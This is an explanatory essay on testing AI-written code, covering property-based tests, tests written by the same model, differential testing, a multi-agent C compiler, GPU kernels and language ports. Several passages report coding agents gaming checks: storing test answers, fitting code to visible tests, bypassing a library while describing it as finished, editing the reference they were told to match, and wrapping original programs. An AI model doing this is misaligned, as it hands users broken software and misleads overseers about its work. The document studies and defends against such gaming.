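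A reviewer can't always judge a defensive check by reading the lines around it. Edward Yang, who works on the machine-learning library PyTorch, writes in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* that models scatter exception handlers through code and test a variable's type even when the rest of the system guarantees it. Yang could paste the review comments into Claude Code and have it fix the lines. But the person who submitted the code either hadn't read it or didn't know about the guarantee, and Yang considers resolving that the main purpose of review. Yang adds that a model has to rediscover such guarantees each time it runs. An assertion would record the guarantee in the code, where both the model and the next reviewer can read it.

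Yang wants fewer checks, while *ContractEval* gives credit for more of them, partly because the benchmark's functions have no surrounding system to guarantee anything. The number of checks matters less than what happens after one fails. A type test that substitutes a default value hides a broken assumption that stopping the program would expose.

The two styles also interfere with each other. Python reports a failed assertion as an exception, and `except Exception` catches it. One such handler can therefore hide every assertion failure in the functions its `try` block calls. In Java, `catch (Exception e)` does not catch a failed assertion.

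*Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* recommends instructing the model to "fail early and visibly" and never to invent default values after an error. A reader of the post advises also having the model review its changes, because it often recognises violations that it failed to avoid. Nobody in the discussion measured either remedy. Parris gives a reason for caution about the review, since a model that reviewed two files passed them on all 15 checks that the scanner had marked as failed, though some of those findings may have been harmless. A linter can find every broad handler without relying on a model's judgment, but someone who knows the system still has to decide which to keep.

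## Unit tests and property-based tests

An assertion checks whatever inputs the program receives. A test also supplies the input, so its value depends on who chose that input and who worked out the right answer. A model that writes a program often also chooses the test inputs and works out the right answers.

### What a set of passed tests guarantees

Passing tests on hand-picked inputs proves only that the program is right on those inputs. A tester who draws inputs at random from real use can conclude more. Suppose a program is wrong on a share p of the inputs that users give it. It passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p = 1% and n = 300, that probability is about 0.049.

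A program that fails on at least 1% of inputs would therefore pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time, so 300 passes put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The probability that the program's failure rate is below 1% also depends on how often its author writes good programs, so it may not be 95%.

| Random tests passed, with no failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
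| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

A few random tests are enough to reject a bad program, but ruling out rare failures takes far more. A function that runs a million times a day could pass 300 tests and still fail thousands of times a day.

The calculation holds only if the test inputs resemble real use. A date function that is wrong only on 29 February has an 81% chance of passing 300 tests on random dates, because that date comes once in 1,461 days. On that day, every user gets a wrong result. A model asked to write tests usually has no record of real use to sample from, so it makes up examples, and these tend to be short and ordinary.

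The calculation also assumes that nobody fitted the program to the tests. A coding agent violates this assumption when it keeps editing the code until the same tests pass. With enough attempts, a faulty program can pass by luck. Suppose an agent writes 20 programs that each fail on 1% of inputs, and their errors are unrelated. Each has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 random tests, so the chance that at least one passes is 63%. To restore the guarantee, someone has to test the finished program on new inputs.

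Small test suites have misled researchers too. The 164 exercises in HumanEval average 7.7 tests each. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) ran the benchmark's reference solutions on an extended version with about 80 times as many tests, and 21 of the 164 failed. Five of those exercises had ambiguous descriptions, but the other 16 solutions were wrong or too slow on some inputs. Models' measured success rates were up to 29% lower on the extended tests, so scores based on the original tests are likely too high.

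### Testing a property on generated inputs

Every unit test needs an expected result that someone has worked out. A property-based test replaces it with a general condition and leaves the choice of inputs to software. This one tests a Python version of `firstOdd` with Hypothesis, a library that generates inputs:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()), st.integers())
def test_even_number_in_front(l, k):
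    assert first_odd([2 * k] + l) == first_odd(l)
```

The first line makes Hypothesis generate a list `l` and an integer `k`. The number `2 * k` is always even, so putting it at the front of the list must not change the first odd element. The test checks this without containing the right answer for any list.

CodeT5's faulty version, which returned the position of the odd element, fails this test on every list that contains an odd number, because the extra number shifts the element by one place. On [0, 1] it returned 1, which happened to be the correct answer, so it passed a unit test. On [4, 0, 1], the same list with a 4 in front, it returns 2. When Hypothesis finds a failure, it looks for a simpler one, which makes the error easier to understand. Here it could reduce the case to a 0 in front of [1].

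A function that always returns -1 passes this test, so a second property must check that when an odd number is added to the front of any list, the function returns that number. A program that satisfies both properties for every list and passes a unit test that the empty list gives -1 is correct, because any list can be built from the empty one by adding numbers at the front. But Hypothesis tries only 100 inputs by default. By the calculation above, 100 passes limit the failure rate to about 3%, and only for the lists that Hypothesis tends to generate.

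### Different tests miss different bugs

Tanaka and colleagues used the 16 faulty reference solutions to compare the two methods. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write unit tests and property-based tests for each exercise. Each method found 11 of the 16 bugs, and together they found 13. Four bugs made the difference:

| What the function does | Bug | Unit tests | Property-based tests |
|---|---|---|---|
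| Computes a Fibonacci number | Far too slow for large n | Missed it, as they stopped at n = 35 | Found it, as they went up to n = 100 |
| Checks the case of a dictionary's keys | Ignores keys after the second | Missed it | Found it |
| Replaces spaces with underscores | Writes one underscore for two spaces at the end | Found it | Missed it, as no generated text ended that way |
| Returns x if n is prime, otherwise y | Treats 0 and negative numbers as prime | Found it | Missed it, as they used only n ≥ 1 |

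Property-based tests generate inputs that nobody thought of, but may never generate one particular string. A model writing unit tests can include an unusual case directly if it thinks of it. Both methods depend on the range of inputs the model chose, and in two exercises both missed the bug because they never tried numbers much above 1,000.

The Fibonacci property required only that the result be at least 0, which almost any wrong formula would satisfy. The test exposed the bug because the function ran past the 15-second limit.

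These bugs were in the benchmark's reference solutions, so the experiment measures how well a model writes tests, not which bugs models put into code. Tanaka and colleagues also discarded 48 of 468 unit tests and 7 of 146 property-based tests as faulty before counting. At least one unit test was wrong in 12 of the 16 exercises, and a user without a correct solution would have found it harder to identify the faulty tests.

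*From Prompts to Properties* (Bose, 2025) compared unit tests and property-based tests on code written by two older open models, StarCoder and CodeLlama. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 43% to 52% of the programs satisfied every property, and another 29% to 32% satisfied some. The results don't show which method is stricter. Bose concludes that unit tests may overestimate correctness, because StarCoder scored 58.8% on the MBPP exercises with unit tests and 52% with properties, but the 58.8% counts an exercise as solved if any of ten attempts passed. On a single attempt with unit tests, StarCoder scored 49.1%, lower than its score with properties, while CodeLlama scored 53.5%, higher than its 48% with properties.

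Newer work has moved from exercises to large programs. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried two systems in which models write properties for ten programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed after the models' training data ended. Of the other 136, maintainers have confirmed 65 and fixed 23. This is better evidence that model-written properties find bugs people care about than the exercises provided, although the study didn't compare them with unit tests. Specialised fuzzers, which generate random inputs for one kind of program, ran more of the code in the compilers and in PostgreSQL than the two systems did.

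### When the same model writes the code and the tests

Suppose a model misreads one request in ten. If the code and the tests come from independent readings, both will be wrong about one time in 100, and the tests will usually expose a misreading in the code. If they come from the same reading, both will be wrong one time in ten, and every test will pass despite the mistake.

A second cause of shared errors is that the model may be given the code it is testing. If asked to test the faulty `firstOdd`, it may follow `return i` and write a test that expects 1 for [2, 3]. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a case in which a model given a correct function asserted that a result was true, and a model given a buggy version asserted that it was false.

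Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, test code after writing a faulty version of it. They collected faulty programs that the models had written, leaving out those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. Tests that a model wrote in the same session, after the faulty code, detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a new session from the task description alone.

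Adding the description made no statistically significant difference when a model already had the code. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't close the gap. It is therefore worth having the model write tests before the code, or in a session that never sees the code. This removes only the second cause, though, and tests from new sessions still missed three quarters of these faults.

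Measuring how much code the tests run doesn't reveal the problem. Testing the faulty `firstOdd` on the lists [0, 1] and [2, 4] runs every line, and both results are correct. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the tests ran more than 95% of the lines in most setups, whether they caught many faults or few.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and detects the fault if it also expects the right result. They assembled model-written tests into suites that ran every line or branch the full collection of tests could reach. These suites triggered 33% to 39% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%, because the expected results were usually wrong. Detection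 rose by only about 6.6 percentage points when the model worked out expected results from the description without seeing the code.

These figures are for difficult bugs. Hamidi and colleagues first set aside 43,272 of 73,785 faulty programs because almost any test would expose them, then kept only the hardest fault for each task. Model-written tests therefore catch many crude errors, but they are least reliable on the subtle ones that a person would also overlook.

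### Whether an agent's own tests help it

An agent can benefit from a test without relying on whether it passes, because running the code also shows what the code does. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, using the 500 problems from open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. The test files that agents wrote contained several times as many print statements as assertions.

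Models that wrote more tests didn't solve more problems. GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Since the models differ in many other ways, Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions and kept the model the same:

| Model | New instruction | Problems solved before | After | Change in input tokens |
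|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Don't write new tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the differences in problems solved is statistically significant. But both models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer problems, and for Kimi the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. The agents could still run the projects' existing human-written tests. The experiment shows that when those are available, additional tests written by the agent help little and use many tokens.

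Current models have the same weakness. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, series of 20 requests for changes to real Python projects, and checked each change with hidden tests taken from the projects' history. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. When an agent's last tests had passed, its submission still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time. The failure rate for all submissions was 8.6%, which implies about 9% for the other submissions.

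The final pass on an agent's own tests is almost no evidence that a particular submission is right. Of the submissions that failed the hidden tests, 59% had passed the agent's own. Testing may still have been useful, because the agents may have repaired many errors after earlier failures.

The agents then built on their mistakes. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code, and on average the agents completed only 51% of the series. When Cuadron and Gupta told them that a request had failed verification, without giving details, and allowed one repair each time, the agents completed 59%. A second model was a poor substitute for this outside check. When the ten models were used as reviewers, seven accepted 77% to 95% of wrong changes, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of correct ones.

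### Having a person approve the tests

A person can break the link between errors in the code and errors in the tests by judging the tests, without reading the code. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, presents a system for this called TiCoder. The model writes several programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then asks the user whether the test that divides the programs most evenly is correct, so that either answer eliminates many programs.

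In one example, the user wants a function that recognises lowercase words joined with an underscore. This leaves open whether the function should accept more than two words. TiCoder shows the user a model-generated test with the input "aa_bb_cc", and the user decides whether it should be accepted. If the user meant exactly two words, they answer no, and TiCoder discards every program that accepts the string.

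Fifteen programmers tried to pick the correct program, if there was one, from a set of suggestions. They were right 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time when they first judged two tests as right or wrong. When they had to supply the expected results themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement.

Approving a result may be easier than producing it. In one task, the function finds the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the claim that [1, 2, 4, 6] gives 0 correctly approved it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might also have approved 3 if the model had suggested it. After a wrong approval, TiCoder discards every correct program, so users need a way to skip questions they are unsure about.

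They also report that TiCoder raised the success rate of four models by an average of 46 percentage points within five questions. In that experiment the answers came from the reference solution, so the gain is what TiCoder could achieve with a user who never makes a mistake.

In Pythoness (Levin, Gwilt and colleagues, 2025, *Effective LLM-Driven Code Generation with Pythoness*), the developer writes a description, unit tests and properties, and the model rewrites the function until it passes the tests and satisfies the properties. In the one worked example, the model's first program, written from the description alone, passed 469 of 1,111 private tests. Given nine unit tests from the developer, the model revised its code twice and then passed all 1,111.

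Nine tests were enough to expose the first program because it failed 58% of the private tests. A program with that failure rate would pass nine random tests only about four times in 10,000. The nine tests alone would not have shown that the final program was good. Levin and colleagues give an example of a property, that each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two. A function that always returns 0 satisfies this property, so the developer would also need at least one unit test.

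### Code that passes the tests without doing the task

A program can also pass correct tests because its author wrote it to satisfy the tests instead of doing the task. In the extreme case, it checks for the test inputs and returns stored answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, after the reward a model receives in training for a passing result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also uses the term for tampering, in which an agent changes the tests or their expected results.

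How often agents store test answers in their code depends heavily on the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents on programming problems. On 145 clear problems, the agents did this in 0% to 2.1% of their solutions. On nine problems where the tests rejected some answers that the description allowed, the rate was 22% to 44%, or two to four problems per agent. Such tests can leave cheating as the only way to pass, though nine problems are too few for a precise rate. Across a wider range of models, *EvilGenie* found no significant trend over time.

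Longer tasks allow milder forms of gaming the tests. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents build large programs such as a database. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features as a user would. Some agents built features that worked alone but didn't share data, and some stored the visible tests in a lookup table. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was larger for weaker models.

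A gap between visible and hidden test results doesn't by itself prove that an agent was gaming the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that an honest attempt with an ordinary bug can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. The user gets a wrong program in both cases, but someone has to look at the code to tell them apart.

The clearest recent case involves no stored answers. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive table as a library that other programs could reuse. A suite of 222 tests operated the table in a small demonstration program. In six runs without access to the tests, the agent delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests.

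In another 12 runs, the agent could run the tests and see which ones failed, but could not read their code. It used the tests in 11 of these runs and passed 221 or 222 tests each time. But in seven of the 11, it had put some of the table's main functions directly into the demonstration program, while the library's version was missing or unused. One run produced no library, though the agent described the library's parts as finished in its final message. Two of the seven runs were among the six with Claude, and five were among the six with GPT-5.5.

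### Keeping tests informative

Keeping the tests where the agent can't change them prevents tampering, so Cuadron and Gupta ran theirs in a separate container. The agent can still fit its code to tests that it can only read or run. Hidden tests prevent this as long as their results stay hidden too. Ma and colleagues showed the agent only the tests' names and whether they passed, and that was enough for it to build the demonstration program around the tests.

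Stored answers don't work on new inputs, which the agent can't have seen. A property-based test can generate new inputs for each run, and a tester can hold back a random sample of real inputs for a single check at the end. Such a sample also meets the conditions for the calculation with 300 tests.

None of this would have caught the fault in the table library, because the demonstration program behaved correctly. Ma and colleagues found the fault by checking in the delivered code whether the demonstration program called the library. They confirmed it by disabling the library's code and rerunning the tests. In one run with GPT-5.5, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the library couldn't have been doing the resizing. In a run where Claude had connected the library properly, 12 of the 29 failed.

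The effect of instructions is less certain. In half of the 12 runs, the prompt described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Claude used its library in all three runs with this wording and in one of three without it. GPT-5.5 used the tests in two of its runs with this wording, and bypassed its library in both. The two prompts also differed in other ways, and three runs per model with each prompt are too few to distinguish an effect of the wording from chance.

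Hidden tests can be wrong too. Cuadron and Gupta's agents failed 4,787 requests on their first attempts. A model that reran the doubtful cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures, about one in six, to a hidden test that was stricter than the request or contradicted it. Someone has to compare a failed test with the request before asking the agent to repair the code, or the agent may change a correct program to satisfy a mistaken test.

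## Matching a reference output

When models write unit tests, they often get the expected results wrong. A trusted program that already does the job can supply those results instead. The tester runs the old program and the new one on the same input and compares the outputs, which is called differential testing. The new program's output should match the old one's on every input, exactly or within a set tolerance.

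The tester can use the old program as a full specification instead of writing one. Because the old program produces an output for every input, including cases nobody wrote down, software can generate millions of inputs and compare the new program's output with the old one's on each.

Matching a reference output makes the reference program's mistakes part of the specification. Suppose an old Java version of `firstOdd` tests for oddness with `% 2 == 1`, and a model translates it line by line into Python. In Java this test misses negative odd numbers, so the old version returns 5 for the list [-3, 5]. In Python the remainder of -3 divided by 2 is 1, so the translation correctly returns -3. The comparison fails, and an agent told to match the reference would have to reproduce the bug. The user may want that if other software depends on the old behaviour.

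A tester who tried only positive numbers would miss this difference, because a comparison covers only the inputs tested. If a program of 100,000 lines prints one wrong number, the mismatch doesn't show which line to repair. Much new software also has no original to match.

Even the most trusted programs have bugs. Yang, Chen and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs after three years of testing compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid input. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* (2026) describes a programmer using Codex to find five more bugs in one part of LLVM, which the standard Rust compiler relies on.

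### A C compiler built by 16 agents

A project at Anthropic nearly stalled in February 2026 because errors were hard to locate. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust, without internet access. The compiler was meant to compile Linux.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and no agent or person assigned tasks. To claim a task, an agent wrote a file such as `parse_if_statement.txt` to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's, and a script started a new session.

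Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and their feedback. The tests printed only a few lines and wrote the details to a file, so they didn't fill the model's prompt. Claude would also spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run, so it could tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered every test.

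While many separate tests were failing, the agents could divide them up. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent worked on getting it to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis.

This stopped working when the agents had to compile the Linux kernel, which was a single task because the kernel either works or doesn't. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one.

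Carlini's solution used GCC, an established C compiler, as the reference. A C program consists of many files that are compiled separately, so GCC can compile some and Claude's compiler the rest. A new test script used GCC for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler for the others. If the resulting kernel worked, the agent could rule out the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent passed some of those files back to GCC and tried again.

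To see why this helped, suppose the new compiler gets 20 of 2,000 files wrong. A kernel built entirely with it always fails, and every agent sees the same first crash. If each agent instead uses it to compile only 100 random files, each kernel contains one bad file on average, and two agents share a bad file only about 5% of the time. Seven rounds of halving then narrow the 100 files down to one. The agents have different bugs to fix, and each knows which file to look at.

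Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Simple halving can miss these, because the error disappears when the two files end up in different halves. Carlini found them with delta debugging, a more thorough way of shrinking a failing set.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a version of Linux that boots on three processor families. On one of these, x86, an early stage of booting requires 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that stage.

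The method requires parts that can be swapped between the two programs. GCC and the new compiler could each compile some of the kernel because both produce files that fit into it. A new program with a different internal structure from the original usually has no such parts.

### Bugs that remained after the tests passed

*Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026) reports that the compiler still had 34 easily found miscompilation bugs, even though it passed large test suites and compiled Linux. A miscompilation occurs when a compiler accepts a valid program and silently produces machine code that does the wrong thing.

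Regehr's remedy is to add random program generators to the loop in which agents build and test a compiler. His research group wrote two, Csmith and YARPGen, which produce a new C program for every test. Csmith doesn't compute the expected output of its programs, so the tester compiles each one with two compilers and compares the outputs. YARPGen computes the expected output as it generates each program, so the tester doesn't need a second compiler.

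In an early trial, Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, errors that the fixed tests had missed. In an earlier post, Regehr (2026) gives an example that divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. The larger number fits into 32 bits only if the program treats it as unsigned, meaning never negative. Most of the bugs that Regehr went on to fix came from confusing signed and unsigned numbers.

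Random programs are long, which makes errors hard to trace. Regehr used a tool that keeps deleting parts of a failing program as long as the failure remains, usually until only a few lines are left. Codex received these lines, with GCC and LLVM as references, and repaired the compiler. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs ran overnight without a miscompilation. Regehr then switched to Csmith, and about 200,000 of its programs also ran without one.

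The Csmith result is the more convincing of the two because the repairs had all come from YARPGen failures, so Codex had fixed general faults instead of fitting the compiler to one generator. The result also supports Regehr's claim that the bugs would not have remained if the generators had been part of the development loop from the start. Neither post explains how the 11 repairs relate to the count of 34 bugs, though one repair can fix several failures.

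By the calculation for random tests, 200,000 passes put the failure rate below about 1.5 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, but only for the kind of program the generator writes. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) report that Csmith eventually stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, and that other methods then found many more. They conclude that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler. Regehr expects Claude's compiler also to contain more bugs that a generator missed for this reason.

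Differential testing can also raise false alarms, because two correct compilers may give different results for a program with undefined behaviour. One of the shortened programs had undefined behaviour, and Codex tried to fix a compiler bug that didn't exist. Regehr noticed and discarded the change.

Comparing outputs also leaves other qualities unchecked. None of the tests of Claude's compiler compared speed, and Carlini reports that the programs it builds run less efficiently than those GCC builds with all optimisations switched off.

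### GPU kernels that pass and are wrong

Reference comparison is the standard check for GPU kernels, which are functions that run on a graphics processor in thousands of parallel threads. The reference is usually the same calculation in PyTorch. Language models now write many of these kernels for use in AI systems.

The outputs rarely match exactly, because computers round after each operation and a fast kernel does the operations in a different order. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The usual check therefore accepts an output x if it is close enough to the reference output y:

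|x − y| ≤ a + r × |y|

Here a is the absolute tolerance and r is the relative tolerance. If both are 0.01, a reference value of 2 allows an error of up to 0.03. The benchmark KernelBench applies such a test to five random inputs of the same shape (the same number of rows and columns).

Agents also use this check while they work. *CuTeGen* (Saba, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a kernel, the software compares its output with PyTorch's on random inputs, and the model receives any mismatch as feedback. Once the kernel passes, the model tries to make it faster and the software checks it again. Because the software checks many versions, a weak check has many chances to pass a faulty one.

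Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested this check on 24 kernels, 15 correct and 9 with a planted bug. Sarkar modelled the bugs on mistakes that earlier work had documented in kernels written by language models, such as a missing square root. All 9 faulty kernels passed the usual check, which compares a kernel's output with the reference on one input shape, within a tolerance.

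Sarkar's replacement varies the shape and the number format, uses a more precise calculation as the reference, and sets a separate tolerance for each operation. The sizes include awkward ones, such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025. This check rejected all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. With one more kernel of each kind added, the verdicts were the same on five GPU models.

The bug in softmax shows why the sizes matter. Softmax turns a row of numbers into probabilities by replacing each number x with e^x and dividing by the sum of these values. The GPU processes the row in blocks of a fixed size. If a block has room for four numbers and the row has three, the kernel has to fill the spare place with minus infinity, which adds 0 to the sum. The faulty kernel filled it with 0, which adds e^0, or 1. For the row [0, 0, 0], each probability should be 1/3, but the faulty kernel would give 1/4.

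A row of 256 numbers fills its block exactly, with no spare places, so the faulty kernel gives the right output. It failed 0 of 10 tests on regular shapes like this and 6 of 10 on boundary shapes. Testing more random numbers in rows of 256 would never have exposed the bug, however strict the tolerance.

Other bugs in the set gave wrong results on almost every shape, and Sarkar says they passed mainly because the tolerances were loose. One kernel omitted a factor of 0.5 from GELU, a function used in neural networks, so it returns twice the correct value, for example 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1. This kernel can pass a check only if the tolerance is far wider than rounding requires or the test inputs are very small. A stricter tolerance would probably catch such bugs even with a single shape, so they are weaker evidence against the method than the softmax bug.

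Because Sarkar planted the bugs, the experiment shows that such mistakes can pass the check, but not how often models make them. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) reports two cases that nobody had planted. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote kernels for 100 KernelBench problems, retrying until each passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the 100 kernels were empty.

The test inputs may have caused the problem, though Vedadi Gargary and colleagues blame the tolerance. The two kernels were supposed to compute ELU and hardtanh, which both leave numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged. If all the test inputs were in that range, a program that returned its input unchanged would match the reference exactly and pass at any tolerance.

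Requiring identical outputs would not work either. Only 15 of the 100 kernels matched the reference bit for bit, but Vedadi Gargary and colleagues examined 14 of the others in full and proved that 11 computed the same function as the reference, apart from rounding.

An exact comparison does work between two runs of the same kernel on the same input. If the outputs differ, the result depends on which thread finished first, which is usually a bug. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues planted faults in how threads wait for each other, and repeated runs exposed 92 of 143 faulty kernels. Exposing two of the 92 also required delaying some threads artificially. In 28 of the 51 kernels that the runs missed, the fault never changed the final output.

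A team can test its own comparison the way Sarkar tested the comparisons used in the benchmarks. In its guide to moving large programs to another language, Anthropic (2026) recommends running the comparison on the original program, which must pass, and then on deliberately broken code, which must fail.

### Ports that reproduce the original exactly

The clearest successes come from ports, where a developer moves an existing program to another language and wants nothing else to change. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes using Claude Code and Codex to translate the first half of the Ladybird web browser's JavaScript engine from C++ into Rust. This half reads a JavaScript program, builds a tree that represents its structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out.

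Kling required the Rust version to produce exactly the same bytecode as the C++ version. The port was about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, while Kling would have expected it to take months by hand. The trees and the bytecode were identical, and none of the 65,359 tests showed a regression. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running and compared their output for every script on every page. By the end of the month, the Rust version was on by default (Ladybird, 2026).

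Comparing bytecode is a stronger check than comparing what the JavaScript programs print. If both versions translate a program into the same bytecode, the engine will run it the same way on every input, not only the tested ones. The two versions could still produce different bytecode for a JavaScript program that nobody has tried.

In matching decompilation, the recovered C code must compile to exactly the machine code of the original program. When it does, the two behave identically on all inputs, and nobody has to run the program to check. *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* (Willison, 2025) describes how Chris Lewis uses Claude to do this for a Nintendo 64 game from 1999.

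Kling's Rust code copies details of the C++ version, such as how it assigns registers (numbered storage places), because the bytecode would otherwise differ. Kling accepts that the result isn't good Rust and plans to simplify it after retiring the C++ version. Kling also decided what to port and in what order, gave the agents hundreds of small prompts, and had different models review the code for mistakes.

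The programmer vjeux left Claude Code to work alone for much longer stretches on porting Pokémon Showdown, a Pokémon battle simulator, from JavaScript to Rust, a language vjeux had never used. At first vjeux asked for a line-by-line translation and checked only that it compiled. Claude wrote thousands of lines that compiled, but it had simplified anything complicated and defined a battle move in two incompatible ways in different files.

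For the next attempt, a script copied each JavaScript function into the Rust code as a comment, next to where its translation would go, and each function got its own file. Once most of the code was in place, Claude compared whole battles. Both versions started from the same seed, a number that determines every "random" event in the battle, so they should have gone through the same states. A second script printed every random number and action for a single step, which showed where the two versions differed.

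Over three weeks Claude fixed about one difference every 20 minutes, first on 100 battles and eventually on 2.4 million. At the end, 80 battles still differed, about 1 in 30,000. The comparison was not the only change from the first attempt, so we can't credit it with all of the improvement. But the first version had compiled, and without a comparison vjeux took some time to realise how bad it was.

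Claude also took shortcuts, writing special cases to make a particular test pass and sometimes editing the JavaScript comments it was supposed to follow. An agent that can change the reference can make any program match it, so the reference needs the same protection as a hidden test.

miguelconner, in *Engineer Two*, gives a secondhand account of a similar project with the game SimTower. An agent that tried to reconstruct the game from its machine code went round in circles. It succeeded when the developer ran the original in an emulator and had the agent compare the state of the two games byte by byte, stopping at the first difference.

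### What the successful ports have in common

These projects had advantages that the usual check on GPU kernels lacks:

| Project | Why runs are comparable | What the developer compared | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird's JavaScript engine | The same program always gives the same bytecode | Syntax trees and bytecode | 65,359 tests, plus live web pages |
| Pokémon Showdown | Both versions use the same random seed | The battle, step by step | 2.4 million generated battles |
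| GPU kernels, as KernelBench checks them | Only roughly, because rounding differs | The final output, within a tolerance | Five random inputs of one shape |

The successful ports were deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same result. Any difference, however small, was therefore real, so nobody had to choose a tolerance that might hide it.

Their intermediate states were also visible, which helps to locate errors. If the syntax trees differ, the fault is in the part that reads JavaScript. If the trees match but the bytecode differs, the fault is in the part that generates bytecode. In a battle, the first step at which the states differ narrows the search to the code that ran in that step. The random subsets of files served the same purpose for the C compiler, because a failed kernel boot doesn't show where the error is.

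Finally, there were many inputs to compare. Anthropic describes a port with far fewer, in which Mike Krieger had agents turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript. A script ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results, and agents made repairs until all seven matched. Claude then designed a larger set of tests, ran it four nights in a row, and still found small faults. Bun's port from Zig to Rust passed its entire existing test suite before the merge, but 19 regressions surfaced afterwards.

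People are more likely to write about ports that worked, so these accounts don't show how often such projects succeed. The benchmark *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) gave nine models 200 working programs with their documentation, but not their source code, and asked them to rebuild each one. The models could run the original programs as often as they liked. No model passed all the hidden tests for any program, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs.

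One reason may be that the agents stopped early. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls per program and GPT-5.4 only 16, although the limit was 1,000 steps. An agent can learn what a reference program does only on the inputs it tries, and these agents tried few. In the Pokémon port, by contrast, a script kept restarting Claude for weeks, and Claude could see from a list of failing battles what to look at next.

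Newer models that had the source code to work from have done better. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), models translate whole programs into another language. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led at the end of October, passing 70% of the hidden tests. Exact reproduction was still rare. Claude Fable 5 achieved it on 6 of 120 translations between modern languages, and no other model did on any. Vals AI has since revised the tests, so faults in the tests may have caused some of the failures.

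The easiest way to match a program on every input is to write a wrapper, which runs the original program and passes on its output. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and checked their attempts for wrappers and for lookups of the original source code. Language models reviewed the attempts and flagged 20% to 36% of those by three of the four models, mostly for looking up the source. Vals AI gives no marks to a submission that wraps the original, because its output would match perfectly without any translation.

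## Programs proved to meet a specification

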